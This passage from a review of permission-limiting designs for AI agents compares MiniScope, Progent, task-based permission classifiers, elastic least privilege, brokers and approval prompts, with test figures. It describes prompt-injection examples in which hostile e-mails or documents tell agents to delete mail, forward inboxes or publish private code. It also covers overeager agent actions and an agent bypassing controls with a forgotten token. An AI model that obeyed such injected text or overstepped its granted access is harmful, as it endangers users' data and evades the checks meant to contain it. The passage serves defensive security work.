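on condition that the selected scopes cover every operation in the plan. Taking the narrowest scope for each operation separately doesn't always give the best answer. Two scopes with four operations each cost 8, while a single scope with five operations might cover the same plan at a cost of 5. Such choices are common, since more than one scope covers 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations.

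The number of operations a scope allows is a crude measure of access. Google Calendar's scope for reading public events allows more operations than its general scope for reading events, so MiniScope treats it as broader, even though it covers only public events. Xu also notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one smallest set. If there are several, MiniScope may choose one that some owners wouldn't.

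In the paper's example attack, a user asks the agent to answer an e-mail about an event, and the e-mail contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope prompts the user for full access to Gmail. The user can see that a reply doesn't require this and refuse the request. The task then stops, which protects the mailbox but leaves the e-mail unanswered. If the attacker had only changed the recipient of the reply, MiniScope wouldn't have detected the change, because one permission covers sending mail to anyone.

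Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. For requests that involved several applications, MiniScope increased the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. When GPT-5 chose the permissions instead, the average was 20.50 seconds, and each request cost about six cents more.

The number of permission questions users face depends on how they answer them. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, with about 500 requests, users had to confirm permissions for 18% to 60% of requests, or about one to three times a day. One simulated user had to answer about a quarter as many questions as they would have if every operation needed its own approval.

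MiniScope also showed that some products could give up access without losing function. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions ChatGPT and Claude requested to connect to other services with the permissions their tools needed.

| Connection | Operations the requested permissions allowed | Operations the smallest sufficient permissions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
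| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude to Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connection offered only reading, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete mail. For Claude's Google Drive connection, the additional permission was optional. These details date from December 2025, and both companies may have changed their connections since.

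Removing the extra permissions reduces access with the least loss of usefulness, because no task depends on them. The evaluation is less informative about harder cases because it measured permissions, delay and confirmations, but not how many tasks the agent completed or how many attacks failed.

### Rules for each action

Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), controls the details of each action, such as who receives a message. A language model writes the rules for each task, and ordinary software enforces them. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice.

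1. The model writes rules based on the user's request. They allow the agent to search for Alice's e-mail and nothing else.
2. The e-mail asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. These expand the agent's access, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the rules so that the agent can post only to that name, and this takes effect automatically.
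4. One of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the model falls for this and proposes a rule that allows it, the new rule needs approval.
5. If the approver refuses, Progent blocks the forwarding, and the agent can still post the summary.

Progent has to tell an expansion from a narrowing without relying on the language model, which hostile text might mislead. If *A*(*P*) is the set of actions that the rules *P* allow, new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only if

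*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones didn't. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical statements, makes this comparison. The agent's access can therefore only shrink between approvals.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with hidden attacks. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which also wrote the rules.

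| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No protection | 39.9% |
| Rules based on the user's request, never updated | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

The success rate of attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the rules written before the agent had read any outside text accounted for about 96% of that reduction. In many of the requests, the goal was clear enough for the model to work out the necessary actions in advance. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, and only 6% of rule updates were expansions that would need approval. On another test, ASB, the success rate of attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with little change in completed tasks.

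Newer models have less to gain because they resist more attacks unaided. With Claude Sonnet 4 running the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%, which is still a large proportional improvement. However, the researchers allowed non-sensitive reading tools in every AgentDojo task, so these results mostly show how well Progent limits what an agent can change or send.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's protection depends on correct rules and that people make mistakes when writing them. It adds that hostile text could cause an update to loosen the rules. The approval step guards against this only if the approver recognises the hostile request. Progent also can't control an agent that works by clicking on a screen, or stop an agent from giving its user a misleading answer.

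Both systems check requests before they reach the service, but the user's real token can still allow much more than those requests. According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a service that receives an ordinary OAuth token can't tell the intended action from any other the scope permits. PAuth, the source of the earlier example about paying Bob $100, would instead tie an authorisation to the exact operation. Someone who stole an authorisation for one payment to Bob could do far less with it than someone who stole a token for transfers in general.

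### Predicting permissions from the task description

A company can also set an agent's permissions before the agent starts planning. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a design with three layers. The first limits an agent to what its department may use. The second is a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. The third is a set of rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests.

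The test used 600 invented tasks from six departments of an invented company. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counted for one, two or three points depending on its risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions had 31 points of access.

| Design | Share of the 31 points removed |
|---|---|
| Department limits | 27.9% |
| Classifier | 84.2% |
| Department limits and classifier | 84.4% |
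| All three layers | 84.4% |

A department's permissions have to cover all of its work, while most tasks need only a few of them, so the classifier could remove much more. But the measure also counts needed permissions that the design takes away, so a classifier that refused everything would score 100%.

The classifier withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks, or 23% with the department limits added. Those tasks would fail unless the user approved more access. Noyan had required in advance that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission and that at least 90% of granted permissions be correct, averaged across the 15 types. No version met both requirements.

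Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model that received only six examples, withheld necessary permissions less often, in 11% of tasks. But it granted unnecessary ones in 42%, compared with 23% for the trained classifier at the same settings. A company could choose between them based on whether it worries more about failed tasks or excess access.

The rules against combining certain permissions had no effect while the classifier worked, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, they reduced access by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair, but failed because the department had both. Noyan suggests blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second permission of a pair, but hasn't tested this.

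The design looks promising for removing access, but it isn't yet reliable enough for a company to leave tasks unattended. The test included no attacks. A hostile task description could lead the classifier to grant too much access, so the description has to come from a trusted source.

### What if the request is vague or changes midway?

A request such as "do what Alice's e-mail says" contains very little information for a classifier to use. MiniScope and Progent can handle such requests better because they reassess permissions once the agent has more information. According to Xu, the MCP standard also recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed.

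Access is harder to limit when a request is vague. If a user asks an agent to tidy a mailbox, software can't determine whether that includes deleting old messages. It could let the agent read and move mail but ask the user before allowing deletion. This would prevent some mistakes, but the agent could still move messages that the user wanted to keep in the inbox.

Adding permissions during a task also creates privilege creep unless something removes them. Yu and colleagues distinguish between authorising each action correctly and keeping access small over time. Their step-by-step regime removed each permission after use. MiniScope discards session permissions when a conversation ends, so a long conversation can still collect many.

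The proposal for elastic least privilege by Parkinson and colleagues is designed to limit both how much access an agent gets and how long it keeps it. The owner gives the agent a small set of permanent permissions and sets a wider limit on what it can borrow. The agent can never hold certain combinations, including access to private data together with untrusted text and a way to send or change things. Borrowed permissions expire, and borrowing them uses up part of a budget that refills over time.

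The cost per minute is

*s* × Σ *hw*,

added up over the borrowed permissions. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor *s* is 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. With one of three dangerous properties, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The software refuses the third outright.

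Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that has a budget of 600 units. Asked to fix a failing build, the agent first borrows permission to read the code for 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later it also borrows permission to write, which raises the cost to 14 units a minute. It returns both permissions after another six minutes, having spent 93 units. Borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would have cost 240.

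In another task, the agent reads hostile text with instructions to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository after another, and each uses more of its budget than the last. After eight, too little budget remains for a ninth, and the owner receives a single request covering 22 more. The software blocks the agent from publishing anything because the session already contains untrusted text and private data. It would do so even if the budget were unlimited.

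The ban on combinations would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner made an exception. The budget limits how long an agent holds extra access, but this helps only partly because an agent can leak a file in seconds. The guarantees also hold only if every route to the owner's accounts goes through the system. An agent that found a forgotten token in a file, as PocketOS's did, could bypass the system.

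The elastic proposal wouldn't make a vague request clearer either. A broad interpretation would cost more than a narrow one, which should encourage the agent to start small if it considers prices. In the labelling experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, however, labels often only delayed the use of a powerful tool. The elastic proposal has been tested only in an illustrative simulation with numbers its authors chose, so nobody has shown how many real tasks it would delay or prevent.

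The right amount of access can change even when the task doesn't. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. If markets become volatile, the system could require human approval or reduce the size of the agent's trades. It would also reject an order that it had approved before the change but not yet sent. Shajari tested this only in simulated trading, where the software followed the rules as intended, so the results don't show how well such rules would work for an assistant's errands.

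### Keeping the token away from the agent

Like Composio's vault and Meta's Sentinel, MiniScope is a broker, meaning software that keeps the user's credentials and makes requests on the agent's behalf. Hostile text therefore can't make the agent reveal a token, and the broker can refuse requests or immediately stop serving the agent.

As with Sentinel, an attacker who can give the agent orders may not need the token, so a broker needs narrow rules as well. The broker also can't protect copies of credentials stored elsewhere, such as keys in files the agent can read.

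The broker becomes a target because it holds the credentials that it keeps from the agents. In MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues' design, those credentials can also allow more than the agent is currently permitted to do. MiniScope applies the narrower limits itself, so an attacker who controlled it could ignore them. In the elastic proposal, the system issues a short-lived credential with only the borrowed permissions, so an attacker who stole one would get less access.

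How much a break-in exposes depends largely on where the broker runs. MiniScope can run on a user's device, where a break-in would expose one person's accounts instead of thousands of people's. Composio's changes after its breach, such as separate encryption keys for each project, reduce the risk of a shared store without removing it.

MiniScope appears to slow the agent's work only slightly. Its checks, including the search for the smallest permissions, added between 1% and 6% to the time a request took. Building and guarding the broker is probably a larger burden, but the test didn't measure it.

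### An account of the agent's own

An owner can also give the agent its own account. A bookkeeping agent's account might let it read only one folder of invoices and write to only one spreadsheet, while its owner uses a different account for mail, contracts and everything else.

| | The agent uses its user's account | The agent has its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | It may be able to do everything the user can | It can use only what someone grants to it or shares with it |
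| Logs | Its actions can be hard to tell from the user's | Its actions appear under its own name |
| Withdrawal | Ending its access may also log the user out | An administrator can disable its account while the user keeps working |

OAuth already provides some of these benefits, because a user can revoke one application's access and many services record which application made a request. A separate account helps most when an agent would otherwise run in the user's browser or under the user's computer account.

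Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns about agents that lack permissions limited to their role and a managed identity, which is an account the platform maintains for a piece of software. If their controls are badly configured, such agents can read or change sensitive data that nobody meant them to reach. Microsoft sells identity services, but the advice is sound. Microsoft also says that companies are deploying agents faster than they are adapting their identity and permission systems.

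A separate account can still have broad access. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis by a security vendor in which the accounts of people and software used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite research that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. If an agent's job keeps changing, its owner may end up giving the new account almost everything the old one had.

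An agent with its own account can also give its users access they wouldn't otherwise have. If an office-wide agent can read salary records, an employee who can't might learn a colleague's pay by asking it. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. To prevent it, the software has to check the permissions of the person asking as well as the agent's own.

Separate accounts therefore work best with a record of who gave each instruction. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and set out three requirements for an agent's important actions: each must be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge by that person afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably meet all three. They also cite surveys that describe the standards for communication between agents as immature in security and identity.

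### Giving a sub-agent less

Some agents divide a task among other agents, called sub-agents. Suppose a coding agent has permission to read and change a project's files and run its tests, and it asks a sub-agent to summarise the documentation. That job requires reading one folder, so the sub-agent should get permission only to read that folder.

In outline, CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets a limit on access for the whole task before the agent has read any files. When the agent creates a sub-agent, it describes the job and requests permissions for it, and any permissions granted must fall within that limit. If the documentation contains a hostile instruction to delete code, a sub-agent with read-only access can't follow it.

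The protection depends on the main agent, which proposes the sub-agent's permissions when it delegates the job. A main agent that usually asks for too much could pass on its full access every time. The limit for the whole task would still apply, but the sub-agent would be no safer than the main agent.

A read-only sub-agent can also return a hostile instruction in its summary. Authority should shrink as agents pass it on, but dangerous text can travel back to an agent with more authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend tracking information separately from authority.

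An agent could also get around its limits by delegating work if each sub-agent got a fresh allowance. Under elastic least privilege, sub-agents share their parent's budget and its record of what the session has read, so an agent can't get more by dividing its work. Progent can set separate rules for each sub-agent or one set for the whole group. A test with a coordinator and six specialist agents used one set because all seven worked for the same user. The shared rules blocked more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

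### How much does human approval add?

Almost all these designs ask a person to approve some increases in access, which helps only if the person refuses the dangerous ones. Tu and Tu report that Anthropic found users accepted about 93% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, its coding agent.

Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show that people approve carelessly. To measure how well approval works, we would need to know how many harmful requests people refused. But a person who has good reason to approve more than nine requests in ten may easily stop reading them.

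Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier makes many of these decisions for the user. In Anthropic's own test on 52 overeager actions, which go beyond what the user asked for, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. Anthropic selected those actions, and even with a random sample of that size, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Tu and Tu also cite outside testing in which the miss rate reached 81%.

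These figures don't show whether auto mode is safer than asking people. If users accepted overeager actions as often as other requests, they would let through about 48 of the 52, far more than the classifier did, but they would probably reject obviously harmful actions more often. A fair comparison would give people and the classifier the same requests during ordinary work.

Asking fewer and clearer questions should help in either case. Progent asks only when a change to its rules would allow something new, and the attack success rate fell to zero when a person reviewed those changes. A reviewer in an experiment may be more careful than an owner in a hurry, though. Parkinson and colleagues suggest grouping related requests and describing them using facts from the software that controls access rather than the agent's explanation, which an attacker may have influenced.

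### How do the designs compare?

The table gives figures where a test produced them. The other entries follow from how each design works.

| Design | Benefit | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest scopes for each task (MiniScope) | Found excess access in six real connections | 1% to 6% more time; questions on 18% to 60% of requests | Moderate for excess access, weak for security: real permission lists but invented requests and no attacks |
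| Rules for each action (Progent) | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% in one test and from 70.3% to 3.9% in another | Little change in completed tasks; 6% of rule updates need approval | Fairly strong: two established tests, though mostly with an older model |
| Permissions predicted from the task (Noyan) | Removed 84.4% of risk-weighted access, compared with 27.9% for department limits | 23% of tasks lacked a needed permission | Weak: 100 test tasks from one invented company, with no attacks |
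| Elastic least privilege | Would limit how much extra access an agent holds and for how long | Would block some legitimate combinations; effect on completed tasks unknown | Very weak: a proposal with a simulation |
| Token broker | The agent can't reveal a token it never sees | Small delay in MiniScope; the broker becomes a target | Moderate: clear reasoning and products in use, but also a serious breach |
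| Separate account | Clearer limits and logs; easier withdrawal | Set-up and regular review | Weak: mostly professional guidance |
| Less access for sub-agents | A deceived sub-agent can do less | The main agent has to request the right permissions | Weak: sound reasoning, but it depends on the main agent's choices |
| Human approval | Successful attacks fell to zero when a person reviewed Progent's rules | The user's time and attention; people accepted about 93% of Claude Code's prompts | Mixed: good results in an experiment, uncertain in daily use |
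| Approval by a classifier (auto mode) | Fewer questions for the user | Missed 17% of 52 overeager actions | Weak: a small company test, with much worse results in outside testing |
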